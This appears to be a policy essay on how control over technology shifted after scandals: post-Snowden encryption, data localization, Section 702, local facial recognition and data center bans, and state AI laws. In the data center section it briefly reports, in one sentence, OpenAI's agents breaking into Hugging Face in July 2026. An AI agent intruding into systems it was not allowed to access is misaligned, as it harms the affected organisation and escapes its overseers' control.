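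Website owners could already encrypt their pages, but they needed a certificate, a digital document that verifies a site's identity, and getting one took effort and often money. In 2015 a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free. Among Firefox users, the share of pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from just over a quarter in late 2013 to half by early 2017 and about four-fifths by 2020. Email changed even more. Most of it traveled between mail servers unencrypted in 2013, but a decade later more than 90 percent was encrypted, according to Farrell and colleagues.

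Phones followed in September 2014, when Apple released iPhone software that encrypted most of the phone's contents with a key that depended on the owner's passcode. Police had been sending locked iPhones to Apple for help, and Apple said it could no longer get into them. WhatsApp, which Facebook bought that year, began encrypting text messages between Android phones in November 2014. On April 5, 2016, it announced end-to-end encryption for every message and call among its more than a billion users, who only had to install the latest version.

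Snowden doesn't deserve credit for all of this. Google had encrypted connections to Gmail by default since 2010, and engineers wanted a new web standard mainly because researchers had found ways to attack the old one. Farzaneh Badii, who studies human rights on the internet, argues in the same collection that the disclosures helped speed up such work by overcoming technical hesitations. For example, encrypting the lookups that browsers make to find a website's address would have seemed too resource-intensive or unnecessary before 2013.

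### How end-to-end encryption works

Under older systems, a message from Ana to Ben might be encrypted on its way to the messaging company's server, but the server unscrambled it before sending it on. A government could read the message by serving an order on the company or by breaking into the server. End-to-end encryption removes that opportunity:

1. Each phone creates a secret key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which it sends to the company.
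2. Ana's phone fetches Ben's public key and combines it with Ana's secret key. Ben's phone combines Ben's secret key with Ana's public key. Both phones arrive at the same number.
3. Ana's phone scrambles the message with that number, and the company passes the scrambled version along.
4. Ben's phone unscrambles it.

It may seem impossible for two phones to agree on a secret number while the company watches everything they send. But a small example shows how they can. Both phones start from two numbers that everyone knows, 23 and 5. Ana's secret key is 7 and Ben's is 3. Each phone raises 5 to the power of its secret key, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder (written "mod 23"), which becomes its public key:

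Ana: 5⁷ mod 23 = 17

Ben: 5³ mod 23 = 10

Each phone then does the same with the other's public key:

Ana: 10⁷ mod 23 = 14

Ben: 17³ mod 23 = 14

Both now have the number 14. The company has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, but not the secret keys or the 14. With numbers this small, it could find them by trying every possibility. Real systems use a related calculation with numbers too large for such a search to work. Someone could still find a shortcut, which is why the NSA was so interested in the AI labs' progress on codebreaking in 2026.

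Control over who reads a message thus moves from one company to the people at either end. A court can still order the company to hand over what it has, but that may be very little. When a US grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

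### What the companies kept

Most services keep more data than Signal does. Even when messages are encrypted, a provider may still record metadata, such as who contacts whom and when, and may hold backups it can read. If a user's phone copies messages to a cloud account that the provider can open, encryption adds little protection against a court order.

The company also writes the software, so it could release a version that copies messages before scrambling them, or give Ana's phone a false public key for Ben and read what she sends him. WhatsApp lets users check for false keys by comparing a code, but few people do. Google's Android has roughly 72 percent of the world market for phone operating systems and Apple has nearly all the rest, which makes the effective number of firms about 1.7. A few firms could therefore take away the power that billions of people gained over their own messages.

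The dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone showed that control had not returned to the state, even after a terrorist attack, but rested with Apple rather than its customers. After two attackers killed 14 people in California in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock one attacker's phone. It obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without limit. Apple refused, and its customers had no say in the decision. In a Pew survey in February 2016, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not. The FBI then paid an outside party to break in and dropped the case.

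Large firms also helped decide how fast encryption spread. Google began ranking encrypted websites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and from 2018 its Chrome browser labeled unencrypted sites "Not secure". The engineer Stephen Farrell notes that encrypting website lookups also shifts control, which remains controversial. A user's internet provider used to handle most lookups and could see or block them. If the browser instead sends encrypted lookups to one of a few large services, control moves from the local provider to that service.

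### Governments that wanted the data at home

Other governments could try to keep their citizens' data out of American hands, even though they could not repeal American surveillance law. One way was data localization, a legal requirement to keep data on servers inside a country. Chander and Lê use the term more broadly, for any measure that specifically hinders the transfer of data across borders, and they examined such measures in 17 countries and the European Union. Some were much older than the Snowden leak. Two Canadian provinces, for example, had restricted where schools and hospitals could store personal data, citing the powers the US government gained under the Patriot Act after September 11.

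Russia went further than most countries. In July 2014 President Vladimir Putin signed a law requiring operators to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia and disclose the servers' locations. Regulators could add websites that disobeyed to a blacklist previously used mainly for sites promoting drugs or child pornography. They blocked LinkedIn under the law in 2016. A separate law required services that let users exchange information to keep records of that activity in Russia for six months.

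Brazil came close to a similar rule. Its Congress had been considering a bill of internet rights since 2011. After news that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, a new version introduced at her request would have let the executive require internet companies to store Brazilians' data in Brazil. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to a tenth of their previous year's Brazilian revenue. Internet companies and civil society groups objected, and the bill became law in April 2014 without the storage provision. It did assert that Brazilian law covers data collected in Brazil, wherever a company stores it. Public anger at the United States was therefore not enough to make Brazil require local storage, even though the NSA had spied on its president.

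Chander and Lê argue that data localization does little to stop foreign spies. The NSA faces fewer legal limits abroad than at home, so data moved from California to São Paulo may lose some protection. The agency also reportedly infected more than 50,000 computer networks with malicious software, which works wherever a server is located. Governments also share what they collect, and Germany's foreign intelligence service passed the NSA about 500 million pieces of metadata in December 2012. Local firms shielded by law from global competition may have weaker security, and storing everyone's data in one place lets an intruder reach all of it through a single break-in.

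Localization works better for a government that wants to watch its own people, because the servers, and often the staff who run them, are within reach of its police. In 2013 Vietnam required many internet services to keep at least one server in the country so that authorities could inspect the data. Yahoo had previously served Vietnam from Singapore, perhaps to avoid taking part in the state's surveillance. Chander and Lê summarize the danger as "censorship + data localization = total control". They also fear that when democracies localize data, authoritarian governments will cite them as a precedent. Russian officials had already used the NSA's spying to justify more control over Facebook and Google.

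Google, which has a strong interest in moving data freely, helped fund their paper through a research award. Their argument is also weakest where a foreign government gets data by ordering a company to hand it over. If a local firm with no American business holds the data on a local server, a US court has nobody to order, although the NSA can still try to break in.

Several governments later drew that conclusion. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, finds that many now want data kept on local servers run by local companies, which he calls "data localization squared". France requires cloud suppliers to government agencies and vital services to be immune from non-European law. According to Chander, these efforts began in earnest with the Snowden disclosures, though Russian and Chinese hacking later added to them. The United States, whose own spying had alarmed other governments,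 later made the same argument. In April 2024 it passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owners sold it, partly for fear that China would obtain Americans' data.

### Europe's courts and the cloud business

The main challenge in Europe came from Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who complained to the Irish data regulator in June 2013 that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to a country where the NSA could read it. The transfers relied on Safe Harbor, a 2000 agreement under which US companies promised to follow European privacy principles. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck the agreement down. It also ruled that national regulators could investigate such complaints even when the European Commission had declared a country's protections adequate, which gave authorities in every member state some control.

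Negotiators produced a replacement called Privacy Shield in 2016. The court struck that down too, in July 2020, partly because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM, did not sufficiently limit surveillance of foreigners or give them an effective remedy in court. A third agreement followed in 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025. Schrems's case gave European judges a veto over transatlantic data agreements, but much of the data kept flowing under other legal arrangements while replacements were negotiated.

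Forecasters expected US firms to lose a lot of business. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester put the possible loss as high as $180 billion. Some customers did openly leave, including the German government, which announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon. But Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled, from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016.

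This growth doesn't prove that the leak didn't hurt Amazon's sales, since Amazon might have grown even faster without it. Market shares are a better test of dispersal. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. Customers were angry about American surveillance but still preferred American services. France had taken a one-third stake in each of two national cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt, but neither became a serious rival to Amazon, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

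### What happened to the surveillance laws

In June 2015, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the program that the first Snowden story had revealed, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to request those connected to particular people or numbers. It gave up this narrower program in 2019.

PRISM survived. Its legal basis, Section 702, lets agencies compel US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress renewed it for six years in 2018 and for two more in 2024. PRISM may have survived partly because it was more useful than the phone records program. In 2014 an independent federal privacy board judged Section 702 valuable but found no terrorism case in which the bulk phone records had made a concrete difference. The phone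 program also affected nearly every American voter, whereas the official targets of Section 702 cannot vote in US elections.

The number of Section 702 surveillance targets reported by the government has nearly quadrupled since the leak, from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. Agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search it without a warrant. Reforms have had more effect on these searches, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), but it also widened the range of businesses that the government can order to help.

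The security expert Bruce Schneier, who worked on the Snowden documents, wrote ten years after the leak that the NSA's legal authorities "haven't been restricted in any way". That goes too far, since the bulk collection of phone records ended, but it is closer to the truth than the idea that the leak brought the agency under control.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that a group of Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data, while Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. The House rejected a short extension the day before the deadline, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all Democrats. Trump later said he would not approve a renewal unless an unrelated election bill came with it. Distrust of particular officials and ordinary bargaining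 probably mattered more in 2026 than anger about the 2013 leak, though the leak had helped make warrants a lasting issue.

The lapse has changed little so far. A court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that surveillance can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. In late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before their party took over Congress, while opponents wanted reforms first.

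If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the government will generally have to persuade a judge that each target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). It could hardly do this for 350,000 people. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

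This shows how much an expiry date matters. If a law has one, a deadlock in Congress can end a power that it would otherwise preserve. But the clause that keeps old orders in force gives officials up to a year to find a replacement, and the president, acting alone, may be able to provide part of it.

Britain responded to the disclosures by writing its surveillance powers into law. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 explicitly authorized bulk collection, some of which the government had previously kept secret. It also let ministers make internet companies keep, for up to a year, records of the services each customer connects to. The act increased oversight too, by giving judges a role in approving the most intrusive warrants. It also allows the government to order companies to remove encryption they have applied. In February 2025, after reports that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to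 provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. They had been able to use it for barely two years, and they lost it without a new vote in Parliament.

### What carries over to AI

Control over the content of private messages dispersed most clearly after 2013, because it moved to billions of users. More governments gained control over where data may be kept, which gave some of them more power over their own citizens. The power to compel companies stayed largely with the US and British governments, and control over the software stayed with a few firms.

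For AI, the nearest equivalent of end-to-end encryption is an open-weight model running on the user's own machine, where the provider cannot read the questions or switch the model off. But encryption uses little of a phone's computing power, and people got it through an ordinary update, whereas the most capable models need far more compute than a household owns. Most people would still send their questions to a company's servers after a scandal, and a model normally has to process readable text to answer it. Some specialized hardware can hide this text from the operator, but a lab that used it everywhere would lose much of its ability to catch misuse, such as the Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. WhatsApp gave up less of what it needed to run its service when it adopted end-to-end encryption.

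A lab's response would depend on how it was involved. Suppose a leak shows that an intelligence agency had been using a lab's model to read foreigners' messages. If the agency had stolen the model or tapped the lab's network, the lab could side with its customers, as Google did. That would be harder if the lab had knowingly built the system, and its customers might switch to other providers. In either case, foreign governments could cite the leak when calling for national AI systems. A citizen who switched to a national system might escape American surveillance, but the local police could then obtain a record of every question the citizen asked.

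Congress might well ban the particular use of AI that the leak exposed and leave the underlying powers in place. After the Snowden disclosures, it banned the bulk collection of phone records but kept Section 702, and even that took two years. WhatsApp took almost three years to encrypt all communications on its service, and the EU's highest court did not rule on Section 702 until 2020. A government that lost trust over an AI incident could keep most of its authority for at least that long, while the models changed several times.

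## Local bans on facial recognition and data centers

Cities can act faster than Congress did after the Snowden disclosures, and local governments have led two campaigns to restrict AI. Starting in 2019, several cities barred their police from using facial recognition, and by 2026 hundreds of local governments had tried to stop or slow data center construction. The results give some idea of whether cities and states can hold real control over AI.

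### What the facial recognition bans forbid

Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored photos, such as mugshots. It returns the closest matches, and an officer decides whether one of them is the suspect. Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches a large collection. If it matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of ten million photos will turn up about 100 innocent people.

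In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to pass the first facial recognition ban by a US city. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within about two months. Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020.

| City | Who is bound | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, May 2019 | City departments, including the police | They may not use the software or any information obtained from it |
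| Boston, June 2020 | City agencies and officials | They may not ask others to run searches, but may use evidence they did not request |
| Portland, September 2020 | City bureaus and, from 2021, businesses in places open to the public | People whom a business scans illegally can sue for at least $1,000 a day |

Portland's rules are the broadest because they cover shops, banks and restaurants. In San Francisco and Boston, a supermarket could still scan every customer's face.

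Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted facial recognition between 2019 and 2021. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so most could still use it.

### Protests and wrongful arrests

San Francisco passed its ban before any wrongful arrest based on a false match became public. Its supervisors were responding to a general fear of surveillance and to research on bias. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. It was wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of every member of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots.

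In the best-known wrongful arrest, in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. *The New York Times* reported the case on June 24, the day Boston's council voted unanimously for its ban, so the story can't have been the reason for the ordinance, though it probably helped later campaigns.

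George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer that May had nothing to do with AI, but the protests over it did more to speed up the bans. They made police power a national issue and gave protesters a personal reason to worry that officers would identify them from video. As in Kingdon's account, the solution was ready before the event. The ACLU had already been campaigning for local bans, and San Francisco had supplied a model.

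Detroit never banned facial recognition, but after Williams sued, the city paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

### What the companies promised

Three large companies also ended or restricted sales of facial recognition during the protests. On June 8, 2020, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its service, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. On June 11 Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law on it, which Congress has not passed.

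These promises had little effect on the police, who mostly bought from specialist companies. One specialist, Clearview AI, had collected billions of photos from social media and other websites, and it made clear that it would keep selling. The companies that made the promises also decided what those promises covered. IBM agreed in 2023 to supply the British government with a biometric system that could include facial recognition. In January 2024 a US Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's software, although Amazon's pause on police use was still in force.

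### Where the bans gave way

Several governments loosened their bans on facial recognition within two years. In 2021, Virginia's legislature barred local police from using the technology without its specific approval. A year later, it allowed police use under conditions including a minimum accuracy in federal tests. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in 2022, as murders rose, its council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. Vermont, which barred police use in 2020, made a much narrower change in 2021, adding an exception for investigating the sexual exploitation of children.

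Police also found ways around bans that were still in force. In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that officers in Austin, Texas, had obtained at least 13 searches through police in neighboring Leander after Austin restricted the technology. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. San Francisco's ordinance forbids officers to use even the results of a search, so the ban failed there because of a lack of enforcement rather than a gap in its wording.

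In New Orleans the other party was a private nonprofit, Project NOLA, which runs a large network of cameras. The council's 2022 ordinance allowed searches only for particular suspects, but for about two years Project NOLA's software scanned passersby for wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. During that time the police and the nonprofit decided how the city used facial recognition, despite the council's rule. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the *Post* revealed them.

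City and state bans do not bind federal agencies. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers began using a phone app that compares a person's face with government databases. Minneapolis had barred its own police from using facial recognition in 2021, but federal agents scanned people's faces there during an immigration operation in the winter of 2025–26. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over practices that included the use of the app.

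The campaign had lasting effects despite the reversals. By the end of 2024, fifteen states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition, mostly through conditions, such as requiring a warrant or allowing its use only for certain serious crimes, rather than bans. Control over local police use has therefore dispersed somewhat, since more legislatures and courts now have a say in it than in 2018, when almost none did. But companies still decide what facial recognition technology to build, and the federal government still decides how its own agents use it.

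### The data center votes of November 2026

Data centers quickly became a ballot issue. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures expected that year, in four states. On November 3 there were 41 in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data center industry won one of them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, cites a total of 45 from the firm Redbud Consulting. Counts can differ because the measures vary. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes zoning disputes over a single site and questions that only ask for voters' opinions.

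Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not officials, initiated more than half of the measures and that 77 percent of voters sided against data centers. Mahoney also writes that, outside the one town the industry won, voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The results in Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, show that this overstates what many of the measures do. The table gives examples. Ohio had 21 measures, and Oregon here refers to the Ohio city, not the state.

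| Kind of measure | Where | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | No data centers |
| Size limit | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centers using more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Voters must approve any development costing over $450 million |
| Refusal of a site | Eldorado Valley, Nevada | No permission for data centers in a particular area |
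| Advisory question | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey | Voters stated their opposition without binding officials |

Voters' reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists worries about the water, electricity and land that data centers use and the noise they make. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors. Mahoney traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight.

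The timing also suggests that AI incidents were not the main cause of the data center bans. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), published on June 30, reported that local governments had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, most of them in 2026. OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July. The intrusion may have added to the hostility, but people already opposed data centers because of their electricity bills.

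The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Of the 430 people who voted, 325 rejected a charter amendment that would have required an independent technical review, more public information, at least one hearing and written findings before the town approved a large industrial project. The amendment would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor, who opposed the amendment, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who had campaigned for the amendment blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

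The Harwood dispute was largely about who gets to decide. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025, and one of the amendment's backers told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The backers chose a charter amendment because they considered it stronger than an ordinance.

### Use bans and building bans

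A ban on using facial recognition can change only what happens locally. Portland's ordinance, for example, protects shoppers only in Portland. A data center can train or run models for people anywhere, so a town that refuses to host one may reduce the compute available to everybody. A ban on building data centers is also easier to enforce because they are too big to hide, whereas a police officer can quietly ask a colleague in the next town to run a facial recognition search.

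The federal government also can't ignore a town's refusal of a data center as easily. It sends its own agents into cities that ban facial recognition, but private developers need local permits, and federal officials have only a limited role in approving data centers, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The institute adds that developers may respond to a ban by moving to a neighboring state with weaker protections. Such a move would leave the world's supply of compute almost unchanged.

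Local restrictions have so far held back little data center construction. In October, after a project-by-project review, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums, but that only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, would probably be late. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the restrictions usually didn't cover a project's site, affect a permit it needed or overlap with its timeline. For example, a project may already have its approvals, or not need the next one until the moratorium ends.

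Most local moratoriums are also temporary. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported in August that the National League of Cities had found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, but only three with permanent bans. The League's list was incomplete, which may be why its total is so far below Chang's. SemiAnalysis made its estimate before the November votes, which added several permanent bans.

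State governments can delay much more data center construction than local governments can. Texas froze certain environmental permits for data centers on September 21, including those for on-site power plants, and Oregon has frozen air and water permits until July 2027. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), SemiAnalysis called a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to its construction forecast. It expected the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, with close to 30 percent of that in Texas. Most of the capacity due in 2027, by contrast, was already under construction. The freeze may delay only part of the Texas capacity planned for 2028, but that capacity is several times the 2.3 gigawatts that all the local moratoriums were likely to delay.

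In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium on new large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed one for a year. Adam Thierer criticized the moratorium in R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) for driving away investment, jobs and tax revenue. In April, Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have paused projects of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

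States can also decide how much power their local governments have. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to adopt one, according to an article reposted in Clean Up City of St. Augustine's *From National Conference of State Legislatures* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute lists a Pennsylvania bill that would explicitly let municipalities prohibit data centers and a South Carolina bill that would forbid local governments to approve them until the legislature adopts its own rules. Both bills would slow construction, but only Pennsylvania's would disperse the decision, since South Carolina's would concentrate it in the state capital.

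### Blocking AI or controlling it

A town that refuses a data center has a veto, which is narrower than control. It can keep the building off its land, but it can't decide what developers train elsewhere, who may use the resulting model or what happens after an accident. The measures Trapnell describes concern land, electricity and approval procedures. A city that bans its police from using facial recognition has more control, because it decides how its officers may use AI.

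Officials can also use a veto to bargain. Chang reports that many communities paused construction to reconsider their policies and negotiate benefits. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a pause is worthwhile only if officials use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and work with the people affected. Barkin and colleagues note that developers can meet many demands by changing a cooling system, paying for grid upgrades or negotiating an agreement with the community. Amazon and Google have begun to give up the confidentiality agreements that angered people in places like Harwood. These concessions give residents some control over how a data center affects them, but hardly any over AI itself.

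In principle, a state could go further and approve large data centers only if their operators reported dangerous training runs or let inspectors in. Voters might well demand this after a major AI incident. If several states with plenty of power and land set similar conditions, they could significantly influence how labs train frontier models. But a state acting alone would risk losing the investment to its neighbors, and many of the towns that voted in November wanted no data center on any terms.

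### Whether building limits protect the largest firms

Limits on new construction can favor companies that already own data centers. If compute becomes scarce, these companies can charge startups more to rent it. New rules also tend to exempt existing sites, as the Harwood amendment would have done. Large companies can more easily afford to improve the local grid or to hold land in several states until one of them grants a permit.

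But a freeze protects the largest owner only against rivals that would otherwise have caught up. In an invented case, three firms own all the compute for frontier training, with 50, 30 and 20 units. The effective number of holders is about 2.6, and a complete freeze would keep it there. What the freeze prevents depends on who was about to build:

| What happens | Units of compute | Effective number |
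|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build | 50, 30, 20 | 2.6 |
| Two newcomers build 25 units each | 50, 30, 20, 25, 25 | 4.5 |
| The largest firm builds another 100 units | 150, 30, 20 | 1.7 |

In the second row, a freeze would have kept two competitors out, and in the third it would have stopped the leader from pulling away. The biggest companies pay for much of the current construction, so a freeze could hurt them most, at least in absolute terms. It could also help foreign developers, since American towns can't stop them from building.

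By late 2026, the local moratoriums had probably delayed too little capacity to noticeably change any company's share of compute. The Texas freeze will be a better test if it lasts, because permits there affect so much of the capacity planned for 2028. If the delayed sites belong mainly to newcomers and the largest firms' share of compute rises, the backlash will have concentrated control over building frontier models, even though it gave more towns and states a veto.

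## Congressional inaction and the spread of state laws

While towns can refuse a building, states can regulate the companies themselves. Twice since 2000, scandals over personal data led to demands for a national law, but Congress did not pass one and the states wrote their own. Both times, a main obstacle was disagreement over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state or local law on the same matter. The same disagreement is now a main obstacle to a national law on AI.

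### How breach notification reached fifty states

In April 2002, an intruder got into a California state data center that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees. The state took about a month to notice the breach and longer to tell the employees. That September, California passed the first law requiring businesses and state agencies to notify people when someone obtains their unencrypted personal data, such as Social Security numbers.

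In February 2005, the public learned that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought data on roughly 145,000 people from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records. ChoicePoint at first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After attorneys general in other states objected, it notified the rest. More than twenty states passed notification laws that year, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to do so.

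Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills from 2003 onward, but only those covering particular sectors, such as health records, became law. Most of the general bills would have replaced the state laws, and many would have let companies stay silent if they judged that a breach posed little risk of harm. People in states with stricter laws would have lost protection. In 2015, 47 attorneys general urged Congress not to preempt state laws.

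### Privacy laws after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. That June, California passed a privacy law that lets residents see the data that companies hold on them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

The scandal helped the act pass, but Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had already started campaigning for a similar ballot initiative in 2017. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018, while it was facing criticism over Cambridge Analytica. Legislators then passed the act in about a week, because Mactaggart had agreed to withdraw the initiative if they met a June 28 deadline.

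Virginia followed in 2021, almost three years after California. That gap suggests that later states were responding more to California's example and the lack of a federal law than to the scandal. By the end of 2025, nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, or twenty counting Florida's, which mostly covers very large companies.

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and given people a limited right to sue, starting two years after it took effect. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it protected Californians less than their own law did, and the full House never voted on it. The Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee thought its enforcement was too weak, while business groups disliked letting people sue at all. Another attempt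 failed in 2024.

The right to sue matters because of the sums involved. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that scanned a million faces could therefore owe a billion dollars. Businesses say that such sums force them to settle weak cases. Supporters reply that without lawsuits, enforcement would depend on overworked regulators. Republicans and business groups generally want a federal law that overrides state laws and gives individuals no right to sue. Many Democrats will give up state laws only for a strong federal standard that includes that right. Each side has usually had enough votes to block the other's bills.

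Each state that passes its own law gives its delegation in Congress something to defend, though it also gives companies another reason to want a single national rule. Casey Newton, in a column summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), notes that the debate over social media after 2016 also produced no meaningful regulation from Congress and left the platforms mostly to judges and juries.

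### Why Congress acted on intimate deepfakes

Congress can legislate on AI when it avoids these disputes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2.

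The act addressed a harm with sympathetic victims, among them teenage girls whose classmates had used AI to create fake nude pictures of them. Its main sponsors came from both parties, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and several large technology companies supported it. Just as important, it left state laws in place and gave nobody a new right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule.

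A related bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who knowingly make or share them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate. The contrast fits the idea that a right to sue makes a bill harder to pass. But this bill targets individuals rather than companies, so business opposition may not explain the delay. Many bills that pass one chamber also never get a vote in the other.

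After a major AI incident, Congress would probably find it easiest to pass a law that takes no power from the states, such as one creating a new crime or a narrow duty. A law deciding who may build or release the most capable models would be much more likely to raise the question of whether to preempt state laws.

### The failed moratorium and the state laws that followed

In May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) nevertheless calls the vote a clear rejection. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt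 through the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) recounts that Congress again declined to block the state laws.

States continued to legislate on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has many of the same requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in May 2026. It is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

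All three legislatures acted before the incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents did not cause these measures.

### The executive order and its results in court

President Trump tried to stop the state laws without Congress by issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, as the law firm Pillsbury explains, so he created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

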